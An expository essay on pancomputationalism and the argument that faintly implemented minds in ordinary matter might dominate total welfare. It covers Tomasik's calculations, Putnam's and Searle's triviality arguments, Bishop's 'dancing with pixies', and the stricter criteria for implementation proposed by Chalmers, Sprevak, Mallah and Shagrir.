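# Pancomputationalism and the total welfare of weakly implemented minds in ordinary matter

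## The argument that ordinary matter could hold most of the world's welfare

Pancomputationalism is the view that every physical system computes, including stones, clouds and single atoms. If this is true and a mind is a computation, pieces of ordinary matter may carry out, faintly or in a very simple form, the kind of computation that makes up a mind. Each piece may then have a very small amount of experience. Matter is so abundant that these small amounts might add up to more pleasure and suffering than all animals and computers have combined. Philosophers have debated the premises of this argument since the 1960s, mostly to find out whether the computational view of the mind is tenable, but few have written about what would follow for ethics.

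The argument has six premises:

1. Whether a system has experience, and of what kind, depends on the computations it carries out.
2. Ordinary matter carries out mind-like computations, at least faintly.
3. A system that faintly carries out such a computation has a small amount of welfare, and the amount is greater than zero.
4. Amounts of welfare in different systems add up to a total.
5. There is so much ordinary matter that its total exceeds the total for all brains and computers.
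6. We should act on the largest total.

If all six hold, the welfare of atoms should concern us more than that of people, animals and machines. Brian Tomasik has come closer than any other writer to defending this conclusion, on his website Reducing Suffering. He was sceptical at first but later accepted that physics might matter enormously, though he describes his reasons as several weak arguments.

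### What the premises mean

Premise 1 is computational functionalism, the view that having a mind, or having a given experience, consists in carrying out the right computation, whatever the material. Functionalism in general is broader. It defines mental states by the roles they play and, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out, leaves open whether those roles are computational. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) call the computational version popular but say that its key term, "computational organization", has no settled definition. They distinguish two readings. On the first, only the outputs a system gives for each input matter. On the second, the steps in between also matter, so two programs that sort the same list by different methods perform different computations. A stone would more easily count as a mind on the first reading,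 because its internal states would not have to pass through any particular steps.

Neither reading settles which physical objects compute. In mathematics, a computation is an abstract set of states with rules for passing from one to the next. A physical system implements a computation when it carries the computation out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) gives the example of a rock that warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, then T+2, then T+3. If T and T+2 stand for 0, and T+1 and T+3 stand for 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1. A NOT gate (a circuit element that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0) produces the same sequence when its output feeds back into its input. A rule that assigns computational states to physical states is called an interpretation, or mapping. On the simplest definition of implementation, the rock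 implements the gate because such a mapping exists. Stricter definitions exclude the case, for instance because the same rock at the same temperature in the evening would cool instead of warming.

Pancomputationalism comes in two forms. In the unlimited form, every physical system implements every computation. The best-known support for this form is Hilary Putnam's 1988 theorem. In the limited form, every system implements at least one computation, or a few. According to *Does Every Physical System Compute?*, virtually everyone who writes on the subject rejects the unlimited form, but many of the stricter definitions they propose still lead to the limited one.

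Premise 2 falls between the unlimited and limited forms of pancomputationalism. The unlimited form implies too much for the argument, since every stone would implement every possible agony and every possible joy, and the limited form implies too little, because a stone's one computation might have nothing mind-like about it. A defender of premise 2 therefore needs a further claim. One option is that matter implements rich computations, such as those of a human brain, but only under contrived interpretations that make the implementation faint. Another is that matter implements very simple computations in an ordinary way, and that even these have a trace of whatever makes a brain a mind. Tomasik considers both. In another essay on Reducing Suffering, he observes that simple computations occur everywhere in physics while computations as complex as a human are exceedingly rare, so the simple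 ones might dominate the total even if each counts for almost nothing.

Welfare, the subject of premise 3, is how well or badly things go for a being. Tomasik writes mainly about suffering, so he is concerned with valence, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience. An experience with no valence would add to the world's consciousness but not to its welfare in this sense. The argument therefore needs a step from "matter is conscious" to "matter can suffer". Tomasik's step is that suffering, like consciousness, comes in degrees. If no sharp line divides conscious systems from the rest, he expects none between systems that can suffer and systems that cannot. Even a vast number of faint experiences would not necessarily add up to a large net amount of welfare, because the pleasures and pains could nearly cancel out.

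Premise 4, additive aggregation, is that a population's welfare is the sum of its members' welfare. A million slight pains of equal size therefore count a million times as much as one. In *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1990) calls this element of utilitarianism "sum-ranking" and the rest of the theory "welfarism".

### Tomasik's arithmetic

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ hydrogen atoms. Earth has about 10¹⁰ humans, 10¹⁹ insects and 10³⁰ bacteria. Count each human as one unit and let s be the sentience of a hydrogen atom as a fraction of a person's. The atoms tie with the humans when

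10⁸⁰ × s = 10¹⁰, that is, when s = 10⁻⁷⁰.

By the same division, all insects tie with all humans if each insect has 10⁻⁹ of a person's sentience, and all bacteria tie with all humans if each bacterium has 10⁻²⁰. At s = 10⁻⁶⁰, which is above the tie point for atoms, the atoms together count for ten billion times as much as humanity. This is domination, meaning that one class of beings contributes so much to the total that the others make no practical difference to it. Tomasik adds that the comparison depends on what the humans are feeling, since a person in great pain would count for orders of magnitude more than a person with an itch.

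The calculation compares the atoms of the whole observable universe with the people of a single planet. Counting inhabited planets elsewhere would raise the threshold, but not by enough to matter. Ten billion planets as populous as Earth would raise it only to 10⁻⁶⁰. Restricting the matter counted raises it much more. A human body contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, so for those atoms together to equal the person they compose, each would need about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁸ of that person's sentience. That is about forty-two orders of magnitude more than in the cosmic comparison, so most of the example's force comes from very distant matter.

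The figure of 10⁻⁷⁰ of a person's sentience per atom is a break-even point, and the calculation gives no evidence that atoms reach it. Much of the argument's appeal comes from how low the figure seems, since insisting on a still lower value can look like false precision. But the true value could be exactly zero, in which case atoms would add no welfare however many there were. Premises 2 and 3 therefore have to rule out zero before the number of atoms becomes relevant.

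### Three small numbers

A statement such as "an atom might matter 10⁻⁷⁰ as much as a person" can mean at least three things. The number may describe the probability that atoms feel anything, the intensity of a feeling for whoever has it, or the degree of implementation, meaning how fully or reliably an atom carries out the computation on which a feeling depends.

Degree and intensity are the easiest to confuse. A faint itch in a healthy brain has low intensity, but the brain implements it fully. An agony that a system barely implements would have high intensity but a low degree of implementation, if such an experience is possible. Bostrom's *Quantity of Experience* (2006) argues that it is, and that a system could have a fraction of an experience whose felt character stays the same. For that reason, it warns against calling this dimension "intensity". The question is still open, and the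 Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* asks whether pains of a fixed intensity could differ in their degree of consciousness.

The probability is p, the degree is d and the intensity is v, with d and v both equal to 1 for an ordinary human experience. Assuming the three simply multiply, the expected welfare of an atom is p × d × v, and the tie comes when this product is 10⁻⁷⁰. Very different views of the world can give that product. Someone who sets p at 10⁻⁷⁰ and the other two at 1 thinks that matter almost certainly feels nothing, but that if it does feel, every atom feels as much as a person. Someone who sets d at 10⁻⁷⁰ and the other two at 1 is certain that the universe contains enormous numbers of faint versions of full-strength experiences. Someone who sets v at 10⁻⁷⁰ and the other two at 1 is certain that the universe contains feelings, but thinks every one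 of them is extremely weak.

The probability p differs from d and v because the atoms are not independent of one another. Hydrogen atoms are all of a kind, so if one of them feels something, presumably nearly all do. Suppose p is 10⁻¹⁰ and d × v is 10⁻⁶⁰. The atoms' expected welfare then equals humanity's, but it is overwhelmingly likely that they have no welfare at all, and there is a one in ten billion chance that they have ten billion times as much as humanity. Fanaticism, the readiness to let tiny probabilities of enormous value decide what to do, is therefore a worry about p. Refusing to act on tiny probabilities does not by itself give a person reason to ignore welfare that certainly exists in tiny amounts.

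### Where the question came from

Tomasik came to the argument by considering the probability of panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic and widespread feature of matter and not a product of the computation it performs. He first learned of the view in the summer of 2006, from a paper by Ng on comparing welfare between persons. In an email he wrote in reply, which he reproduces on Reducing Suffering, he asked whether a non-zero probability of panpsychism might significantly change expected-utility calculations. He supposed, for illustration, that any chunk of matter larger than 1,000 cubic centimetres is conscious, and noted that nonliving consciousness would then exceed living consciousness by many orders of magnitude. But he added that perhaps the expected effect of anything we do to rocks is zero, since we have no idea what it is like to be a rock.

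Tomasik returned to the question after adopting his own form of panpsychism in 2014, in which every physical system has some degree of mind because it computes. The comparison between atoms and humans comes from the essay he then wrote. By then, the small number represented how much to care about an atom rather than how likely the atom is to feel, because Tomasik now regards panpsychism as a moral attitude towards physical processes rather than a hypothesis that is true or false. He says that readers who believe there is a hidden fact about whether atoms feel should still give it a probability above zero.

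Tomasik recalls that Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the long-term future, told him by email that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had also wondered whether tiny consciousness in physics, even if unlikely, might dominate utilitarian calculations. This second-hand account involves two separate small quantities, the probability that such consciousness exists and the amount of it.

### Which premise each camp rejects

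The most thorough opponents reject premise 1. The fourteen objections that Campero and colleagues catalogue include claims that consciousness depends on living tissue, electromagnetic fields, quantum properties or a system's physical causal structure. If any of these claims is right, computation alone is not enough for consciousness. The same survey observes that dualists need not reject premise 1, since someone who thinks consciousness is something over and above the physical may still hold that the right computation brings it about by a law of nature. Putnam and the philosopher John Searle also reject premise 1, but because they accept an extreme version of premise 2. They reason that if everything implements everything, computation cannot be what makes something a mind. Tomasik starts from the same observation but keeps functionalism.

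Standard panpsychists can reach a very large sum without premise 1. Gottlieb and Fischer (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Panpsychism*, examine the version on which experience is the inner nature of fundamental particles. They find it plausible that electrons would matter morally if this version were true, and their reasoning doesn't involve computation.

Functionalists who don't want to count rocks as minds reject premise 2. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) defends this position on the grounds that consciousness depends on organisation that a system physically has, regardless of how an observer interprets it. Bostrom holds in *Quantity of Experience* that the computation of a single logic gate is far too simple for experience, which is a reason to doubt that the simplest physical processes have minds. David Chalmers rejects unlimited pancomputationalism, and the Stanford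 Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him as a supporter of the limited form, but he has also suggested that even a thermostat may have experiences. He therefore denies that a rock faintly runs a human mind, but allows that very simple things may have very simple minds.

Anyone who thinks that consciousness is all or nothing, and that faint implementation is not enough for it, will reject premise 3. Opponents of additive aggregation will reject premise 4, and a welfarist in Ng's sense could be one of them. Tomasik also doubts this premise. He calls summing over separate parts ultimately misguided because the universe is one whole, but he continues to do it because he has no better method.

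People who accept faint welfare in matter but think it is fainter than the break-even point would reject premise 5. Tomasik himself raises a more exotic reason to reject it, which is that we may live in a simulation that computes physics in detail only where someone looks closely. In that case, there is far less matter than there appears to be.

The remaining objections are to premise 6. Gottlieb and Fischer doubt that electron welfare would give anyone a reason to act differently, since nobody can tell whether a given action makes electrons better or worse off. Others reject the premise because they will not let tiny probabilities of enormous value govern their choices. Tomasik also suggests dividing one's resources among several kinds of concern instead of putting them all toward the largest total. His suggested split is 10% for the clear suffering of higher animals, 25% for insects and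 similar creatures, 40% for the digital minds of the far future, and 25% for the most speculative possibilities, including fundamental physics.

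## Why Putnam and Searle thought a rock runs every program

Functionalism appealed to philosophers partly because it allows a human, a robot and a Martian to share a mental state if their very different bodies carry out the same computation. Putnam, whom many regard as the founder of functionalism, helped make this case in the 1960s. But functionalism places no limit on which materials can carry out the computation. The philosopher Oron Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, traces the difficulty to Ian Hinckfuss, who pointed out in the 1970s that a bucket of water standing in the sun could have the functional organisation of a person if someone sorted its states suitably. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam turned this worry into a theorem and used it against the functionalism he had once defended.

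### Machines and mappings

The theorem concerns finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a finite number of states and a rule for moving from one to the next. The simplest kind has no inputs or outputs, so its current state alone determines the next one. For example, a machine with states A and B, and the rule that A leads to B and B leads to A, alternates between them forever.

Putnam relied on something close to the simplest definition of when a physical object implements such a machine, the one on which a warming rock counts as a NOT gate. Philosophers now call it the simple mapping account. Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, says that on this account a physical system performs a computation if and only if some mapping from its actual physical states to the abstract states makes the physical transitions mirror the formal ones. Putnam never wrote out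 a definition, but Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs one from his discussion. This version also requires that being in one physical state causes the object to pass into the next.

The simple mapping account is attractive partly because it adds almost nothing to the mathematics of computation. Schweizer also remarks that nobody thinks it threatens electrical engineering. But it allows almost anything to count as a physical state, including a collection of quite different conditions joined by "or", and Putnam's proof depends on this.

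### Putnam's proof

Putnam starts from two assumptions about physics. The first is that an ordinary open system, one that its surroundings can affect, is never in exactly the same total state twice. A total state (Putnam's word is "maximal") specifies the object's physical make-up in perfect detail. A rock may look the same at noon and at one o'clock, but electromagnetic and gravitational signals from its surroundings keep altering it slightly. Chalmers suspects that there are exceptions, since signals from several sources could cancel one another out. He grants the assumption anyway, because a theorem that covered only systems that never repeat a total state would still be striking. Putnam's second assumption is that physical fields vary continuously, and he needs it only for the question of causation.

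Putnam matches the states of a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 to those of the machine that alternates between A and B. Over seven steps, the machine goes through the sequence ABABABA. Putnam divides the period into seven one-minute intervals. He groups all the total states that the rock passes through in the first minute into one region, s₁, those of the second minute into s₂, and so on up to s₇. Because no total state recurs, the regions do not overlap, and the rock is in exactly one of them at any moment. He then defines state a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and state b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". If a stands for A and b for B, the rock goes through the machine's sequence.

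The same seven minutes also fit a different machine, one that cycles through three states, P, Q and R. Here p is "s₁ or s₄ or s₇", q is "s₂ or s₅", and r is "s₃ or s₆".

| Minute beginning | Region the rock is in | First grouping | Two-state machine | Second grouping | Three-state machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s₁ | a | A | p | P |
| 12:01 | s₂ | b | B | q | Q |
| 12:02 | s₃ | a | A | r | R |
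| 12:03 | s₄ | b | B | p | P |
| 12:04 | s₅ | a | A | q | Q |
| 12:05 | s₆ | b | B | r | R |
| 12:06 | s₇ | a | A | p | P |

The first two columns describe everything that happens to the rock and are the same for both machines; only the grouping differs. In *Mechanical Bodies; Mythical Minds* (2004), the computer scientist Mark Bishop shows that a cup of tea implements a three-state cycle like this one. The same method works for any machine without inputs. We work out which states the machine passes through, then group the intervals to match. A longer run needs more intervals, but we can divide seven minutes into as many as we need. If an hour of brain activity corresponds to some sequence of computational states, we can group the intervals in the rock's seven minutes to match that sequence.

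Putnam uses the clock to pick out the regions that make up state a, but once he has picked them out, whether the rock is in a depends only on its physical condition. Chalmers therefore calls it a misreading to think that the meaning of "state a" changes from minute to minute. A more natural objection is that a is an arbitrary jumble, which nobody would call a state of the rock unless they were trying to prove this theorem. Chalmers doesn't rely on that objection either, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it, and he thinks the line must be objective if having a mind is to be an objective matter.

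Putnam also has to show that a causes b. He imagines a being with unlimited mathematical ability who knows that the rock is in a at a certain moment and what the conditions at its boundary are. By continuity, this being could identify the rock's exact total state. It could then use the laws of nature and the later boundary conditions to calculate everything the rock does next. Chalmers objects that those later conditions already include whatever pushes the rock into b during the following minute. Had the surroundings been slightly different, the rock might have gone from a into some region outside both a and b. Putnam has therefore shown only that a leads to b on this occasion, given everything else that acted on the rock, which is much weaker than showing that a reliably leads to b.

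### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers only the states that the machine passes through. Suppose the alternating machine also had states C, D and E, with rules taking C to D and D to E. The run ABABABA never reaches them, so Putnam's grouping assigns no physical state to C, and the proof gives no reason to think that a rock in state C would go on to D. A machine's trace is the record of the states it passes through on one occasion. Putnam's rock reproduces a trace, but machines with very different rules can have the same trace.

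Inputs raise a similar problem. A machine with inputs has a rule for every combination of state and input, so its possible histories branch, while the rock has just one history. Putnam also accepted that inputs and outputs cannot be mapped as freely as internal states, so for machines that have them he claimed only that any system giving the right outputs for its inputs implements every automaton with that pattern of inputs and outputs. Chalmers illustrates how odd even this weaker claim is with two machines. One answers 0 to every number. The other tests whether the number is prime and then answers 0 in either case. On Putnam's account, anything that implements the first also implements the second.

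Putnam concluded that functionalism collapses into behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only being disposed to behave in certain ways. Functionalists held that the steps between input and output matter too. But if every system with the right behaviour goes through every possible set of steps, the steps don't distinguish one such system from another.

This weaker result gives little reason to think that rocks have minds, since a rock does not answer questions or flinch. But Shagrir points out in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that it rules out rocks only if inputs and outputs must be particular kinds of physical event, such as the stimulation of a sense organ. If anything that plays the role of an input counts as one, an interpreter can map the rock's inputs as freely as its internal states, and the unlimited result holds again.

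The proof also doesn't require the states to have any internal structure. Each of Putnam's states is a condition of the whole rock, so the proof works whether or not the rock has parts. A brain has billions of parts, and what each does next depends on what others are doing, which a list of the brain's successive total states would leave out. Chalmers's stricter definition of implementation requires this kind of structure, and it also requires the unused rules to hold.

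### Searle's wall

Searle reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), he wrote that the wall behind him was implementing the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall has the same formal structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would implement any program, including any that the brain implements.

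Searle gave no proof of his claim. Shagrir credits Jack Copeland with supplying one in 1996, for any object with enough distinguishable parts. Unlike Putnam, Copeland uses the object's inner structure. He labels parts of it as a computer's registers, the cells that hold its data, and lets a register occupy different parts at different times. Copeland didn't welcome the result and went on to criticise the idea of implementation behind it.

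Searle's deeper claim is that computation is relative to an observer, because computational states are "assigned to the physics". He thought a tighter definition of computation, such as one requiring causal relations among the program's states, could probably exclude the wall but would not make computation independent of observers. On his view, an object has its mass whatever anyone thinks, but a voltage is a 1 or a 0 only because someone treats it as one. Bishop notes that one common family of circuits uses five volts for "true" and zero volts for "false", while the RS-232 standard uses a negative voltage for "true" and a positive one for "false". Searle compares computers with chairs. We might find objects in nature that are shaped like chairs, but nothing functions as a chair until someone uses it or regards it as one. In the same way, he allows that a pattern of events in the brain might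 match a program exactly, but denies that this would make the brain a computer.

Putnam's theorem concerns which mappings exist, and on the simple mapping account a mapping can exist without anyone thinking of it. A rock on an uninhabited planet would therefore implement every inputless automaton. For Searle, that rock computes nothing, and even a brain does not compute because of its physics alone. The two claims cause opposite problems for the argument that ordinary matter has welfare. Putnam's result puts too many computations in each rock. If Searle is right, a rock has none until someone interprets it, and a mind that needed an interpreter could not be intrinsic to the rock. A stricter definition of implementation would answer Putnam, but it would not answer Searle unless meeting the definition were also shown to be a purely physical fact.

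In 1990 Searle argued against the claim that the brain is a digital computer. He had already argued in 1980, with his Chinese Room argument, that running a program is not enough for a mind. In that argument, a person who knows no Chinese follows a program's instructions and produces correct answers in Chinese without understanding the language. Searle says he took for granted there that the computer really was running a program, and that he should have questioned this ten years earlier.

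### Bishop's pixies

Putnam's theorem and Searle's wall are not specifically about consciousness. Mark Bishop's *Dancing with Pixies* applies Putnam's method to consciousness and narrows the claim so that the missing inputs and branches don't matter. Bishop argues only that, over a finite period, any open physical system implements the trace of one particular machine running on a single known input.

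His model is a machine that Alan Turing described in 1950. A wheel with three positions turns 120 degrees every second unless a brake holds it still. If we don't know whether the brake is on, each position has two possible successors. Once we know that the brake is off for the whole period, the wheel can only go 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1. Similarly, if any computer's whole input is given in advance, its program runs through a single sequence of states, and Putnam's grouping can match that sequence to the history of a rock.

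Suppose a robot is conscious from when it is switched on until it is switched off, purely because its computer runs a certain program on its sensor signals. Putnam's method matches the computational states the robot goes through to the states of a cup of tea over an equal period. If going through those computational states is enough to give the robot its experience, the tea has that experience too. By the same reasoning, the tea would also have the experiences of every other conscious program, on every other input. Bishop calls these experiences "pixies" and considers their presence everywhere a form of panpsychism. He finds panpsychism implausible, so he concludes that no computer is conscious purely because of the program it runs.

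Douglas Hofstadter objected that a similar device of Searle's was "not science", because nobody can construct the mapping until the program has run. Bishop replies that we can run the robot a second time, from the same starting state and with the same input. It will go through the same states and presumably have the same experience, and this time the mapping will be ready beforehand. This answers the objection about timing, but a robot, or someone calculating what a robot would do, still had to produce the sequence, and the tea contributed nothing to it.

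Another objection, from Peter Fletcher of Keele University, uses the example of a machine that recognises sentences of a simple language. To recognise a sentence, the machine must do more than get that one right, because it would also have to respond correctly to other sentences. Bishop agrees about recognition, which is an ability, but sees no reason why having an experience should depend on what would have happened with some other input.

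Chalmers thinks that whether a system is conscious depends partly on what it would have done with other inputs. Bishop disagrees, and imagines a robot looking at a bright red square while running a program with many branches that this input never triggers. We could delete those branches one at a time until only a straight line of instructions remained. If the unused branches were necessary for the robot's experience of red, that experience would have to fade or suddenly vanish as we deleted them. Bishop finds both outcomes absurd and concludes that "counterfactuals cannot count". Tomasik shares the doubt. On the website Reducing Suffering, he imagines a conscious Python program running on a fixed input. He replaces its variables with the values they will take and removes the parts that won't run, and he finds it strange that this should make the program less conscious.

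A functionalist can agree with Bishop that deleting unused branches makes no difference to experience and still deny that the tea feels anything. After the deletions, the robot runs a straight-line program, but its memory and processor still have separate parts that act on one another, and the same mechanism still carries it from each step to the next. To match this robot to the tea, Bishop also merges the contents of its memory and the state of its program into a single "super-state" for each moment, which discards the structure inside the states.

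### One theorem, opposite conclusions

Putnam, Searle and Bishop all treat the ease of implementation as an objection to functionalism. Schweizer's version of their reasoning shows how many other conclusions are possible. Suppose science one day identifies the computation that makes a human brain a mind. On the simple mapping account, a bucket of water implements that computation. According to functionalists, whatever implements it has a mind. But it is common sense that a bucket of water has no mind. These claims cannot all be true, and the theorem does not show which is false.

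Putnam and Bishop give up the functionalist claim. Most functionalists, including Chalmers, give up the simple mapping account and look for a definition of implementation that excludes the bucket. Schweizer keeps the simple mapping account and agrees with Putnam that implementing a computation is not enough for a mind, but he still expects computation to explain how minds work. In his view, a mind also has to do things such as learn, plan and use language. The bucket does none of these, so there is nothing about it for a theory of mind to explain. Tomasik accepts that the bucket has some mental life, and so denies the claim that looked like common sense.

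Bishop's case against that last option is weak. He says that panpsychism has come to seem implausible in light of modern science, which won't persuade anyone who already takes it seriously. Shagrir points out a consequence that is harder to accept. If the theorem holds without restriction, a human brain also implements every automaton, so each of us should have all possible minds at once. A functionalist who accepted the theorem would have to accept minds in buckets, and functionalism could no longer explain why a particular brain has the particular mind it has.

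Tomasik avoids this by weighting each interpretation of a physical system according to how plausible it is. On his website, Reducing Suffering, he compares minds with tables. Any large enough block of matter contains the shape of a table, if we imagine carving it out, but nobody infers that being a table has nothing to do with structure. We say that some objects are more naturally tables than others, and he thinks the same is true of algorithms. The ordinary interpretation of a brain therefore gets much more weight than the contrived ones, though they still get some.

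The comparison works only if there is no further fact about whether a thing is conscious. Nothing happens to a block of marble when we decide to count the table inside it. Pain seems different, because it hurts whoever has it regardless of how anyone else describes them. Tomasik recognises that he disagrees here with his opponents, who think of consciousness as an extra property that is either present or absent. For them, a contrived mapping of a rock either comes with a pain or does not, and they can't find out which by giving the mapping a low weight.

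## Stricter definitions of implementation, and how much they exclude

Philosophers who reject the simple mapping account disagree about what a physical system must do, beyond passing through states that match a computation, to implement it. Curtis-Trudel, in *Computation in Context*, lists seven kinds of proposed condition (counterfactual, causal, mechanistic, representational, information-theoretic, naturalness and pragmatic) and observes that none has clearly won.

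How much a condition excludes affects the argument about the welfare of matter. A condition might rule out that a stone runs the computation of a human brain, or that it computes anything at all. Most proposed conditions are much better at ruling out the first than the second.

### Rules that hold even when unused

A machine's rules cover what it would do as well as what it does, so Chalmers requires each rule to hold of the physical system as a law of nature does. If a rule takes P to Q, then whenever the system is in a physical state that stands for P, however it got there, it must move to a state that stands for Q. He compares this with gravity. If bodies attracted one another only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of some unusual circumstance, nobody would call the attraction a law. Putnam's rock fails the condition because his proof covers only a single run.

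Chalmers goes on to show that this condition excludes less than it seems to. Suppose a system contains a clock, which can be any part that reliably passes through a series of different states, and a dial, which can be any part that stays in whatever position it starts in. Take a machine with four states, in which A and B alternate and C and D alternate. An interpreter can label the combined states of the clock and dial like this:

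| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

If the dial is at 1, the system runs along the top row. If the dial had been at 2, the system would have run along the bottom row, as the rules for C and D require. All four rules hold, including the two the system never uses, and the clock's reliability protects the transitions from outside disturbance. The same method works for any machine without inputs, given enough dial positions and a clock that doesn't run out. Chalmers thinks most physical systems probably contain a clock, and that marks on a rock could serve as a dial. Sprevak (2012) remarks in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* that one could also put a wristwatch inside the system.

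Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, not that rocks have minds. Each state of such a machine leads to exactly one next state, so its history from any starting state never branches and eventually repeats. A wind-up toy could go through the same sequence of states as a person does in a whole life and still not think, because thinking requires being able to continue in more than one way.

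Adding inputs makes an automaton's histories branch, but it rules out fewer implementations than one might expect. If a device has a dial and records every input it receives, each possible series of inputs leaves it in a different physical state. An interpreter can label that state with whatever state the automaton would have reached after the same inputs. Chalmers shows that such a device implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. A machine that always answers 0 would therefore still implement Chalmers's prime-testing machine, once it had a dial and a recorder. Chalmers calls this result counterintuitive but sees no way around it for automata of this kind.

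As before, this result applies to rocks unless inputs and outputs must be particular kinds of physical event. Without that requirement, as Sprevak points out, an interpreter could treat a thin layer around a rock as the rock's inputs and outputs, and group the layer's successive states by Putnam's method.

### Machines with separate parts

Chalmers's main remedy is to use a different kind of machine, the combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a list of values, such as [1, 0, 1], with one value for each component. Its rules specify how each component's next value depends on the present values of the others. To implement it, a physical system needs a separate region for each component, so an interpreter can no longer assign a single label to the whole rock. The regions must also respond correctly to every combination of one another's conditions.

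Requiring an object's parts to match a machine's components can make an accidental fit much less likely. A machine with three components, each of which is 0 or 1, has eight total states. A complete set of rules assigns a successor to each state, so there are 8⁸ possible sets, or about 16.8 million. Suppose an object has three parts, each with two possible conditions, and its behaviour follows one of these sets, chosen at random. If an interpreter could label the object's total states in any way, there would be 8! = 40,320 possible labellings, and the chance that at least one fits a given machine would be at most 1 in 416. If the parts have to match the components, the interpreter can choose only which part stands for which component (6 ways) and which condition of each part counts as 1 (8 ways). This leaves 48 labellings and a chance of at most 1 in about 350,000.

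With ten components the chance is below 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰. A wall has more than 10²⁵ atoms, but there are at most 10²⁵⁰ ways to choose ten atoms from 10²⁵, far too few to make a match likely. Real matter does not behave at random, so these figures only illustrate how quickly relabelling becomes insufficient as components are added. They also assume that each component has just two states. A real region of a wall has an enormous number, and an interpreter who may group them in any way regains much of the freedom to find a match.

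On Chalmers's account, an interpreter could exploit that freedom only if each region kept a record of the conditions of all the regions, so that every combination left a distinct trace to label. A record of the region's own past would not be enough, because the machine's rules make each component's next value depend on the other components too. With three components, the records triple in length at every step, so after 100 steps they are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times as long as at the start. A machine complex enough to describe a brain would have far more components, and the object imitating it would reach the limits of the universe in the number of steps that a brain takes in a fraction of a second.

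Chalmers concludes that any physically possible object that implements a complex combinatorial machine does so because its parts interact in the right way. He admits that his definition still includes the impossibly large imitators, which he would also like to exclude. One of his suggestions is to require a single uniform mechanism behind each rule, but he leaves the details open.

### What makes two parts separate

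Sprevak argues that Chalmers's defence depends almost entirely on the requirement that the components be independent. Without it, anyone could turn a combinatorial machine back into an ordinary one by coding each list as a number. For example, the list [1, 0, 2] becomes 2¹ × 3⁰ × 5² = 50, so each total state has a single label.

Chalmers stipulates that independent components occupy different regions of space. Sprevak argues that this is not necessary for implementation, since a system could store several values in the same place as vibrations of different frequencies, much as AM radio signals share the same air. He argues that it is not sufficient either, because by Putnam's method each of several neighbouring regions of a rock implements any automaton we like, and changes at the shared borders can stand for the signals between them. The regions together then go through the states of any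 combinatorial machine.

As Sprevak describes it, this construction covers only what the rock actually does. He says it is not hard to make the rules hold for unrealised states too, but he doesn't show how. Chalmers's calculation is a reason to doubt this claim, because regions of fixed size would soon run out of room for the records they need.

A simpler example is a stronger objection to Chalmers's conditions. In *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, Mallah describes a weighing scale with a set of weights, each twice as heavy as the one before, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 grams. Each weight has its own place on the scale, and its presence stands for a 1 in a binary number. If the 8, 4 and 1 gram weights are on the scale, they represent 1101, or thirteen, and the pointer shows 13 grams. Suppose an interpreter labels the pointer positions 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 "prime" and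 all the others "not prime". The scale then gives the right answer for every combination of weights, and the weights and pointer occupy different places, so it meets Chalmers's conditions for a machine that tests for primes, even though it only adds. The computation takes a single step, so no impossible growth is needed.

Mallah limits what the physical state behind each value may reveal. His first rule is that this state must not reveal more about the earlier values that produced the present one than the present value itself does. The scale breaks this rule because we can work out exactly which weights are on it from the pointer's position, but not from the answer "prime". An ordinary AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, can satisfy the rule, because an output of 0 leaves open which of the inputs was 0. Mallah's second rule, which replaces Chalmers's requirement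 of separate regions, is that the physical state behind one value must not reveal the other values at the same moment. The clock and dial break both rules, because their combined position reveals all the earlier and present values.

These rules exclude the known false implementations, but also some that Mallah thinks are genuine. Suppose a single lit square moves around a grid. Its row and its column both depend on the state of the whole grid, so they break the second rule, though they are plainly different features. Mallah adds an exception for such cases, and others for similar problems. The criterion is more precise than "different regions", but each exception makes it less obvious that a single fact about matter determines what computes.

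### Several computations in one object

Even under a definition that prevents rocks from implementing complex computations, a brain may implement more than one. Shagrir illustrates this with a gate that distinguishes three voltage levels: low (below 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (above 5). The gate's output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. The gate computes AND if only the high level counts as 1, but OR if the middle level counts as 1 too.

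| Inputs | Output | Counting only high as 1 | Counting middle and high as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

Both readings use the same voltages and hold for every input, and neither uses the arbitrary groupings that Putnam needed. An engineer could combine such gates into a large device that carries out two different computations of equal complexity at the same time. If one of them were enough for a mind, the other might be too. Shagrir also describes a gate that computes AND on both readings but can be at 0 on one and at 1 on the other. A device made from such gates could run the same mind twice, and one copy might see a red ball while the other sees a blue one.

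Shagrir agrees with Chalmers that very few physical systems implement the complex machines that might be minds, so his example doesn't support the claim that rocks have minds. He takes the example as a reason to doubt that computation is enough for a mind. Chalmers is less troubled, since he already accepts that a computer running two sufficiently complex programs could have two minds. For anyone adding up welfare, the example means that the number of minds may not equal the number of brains and computers.

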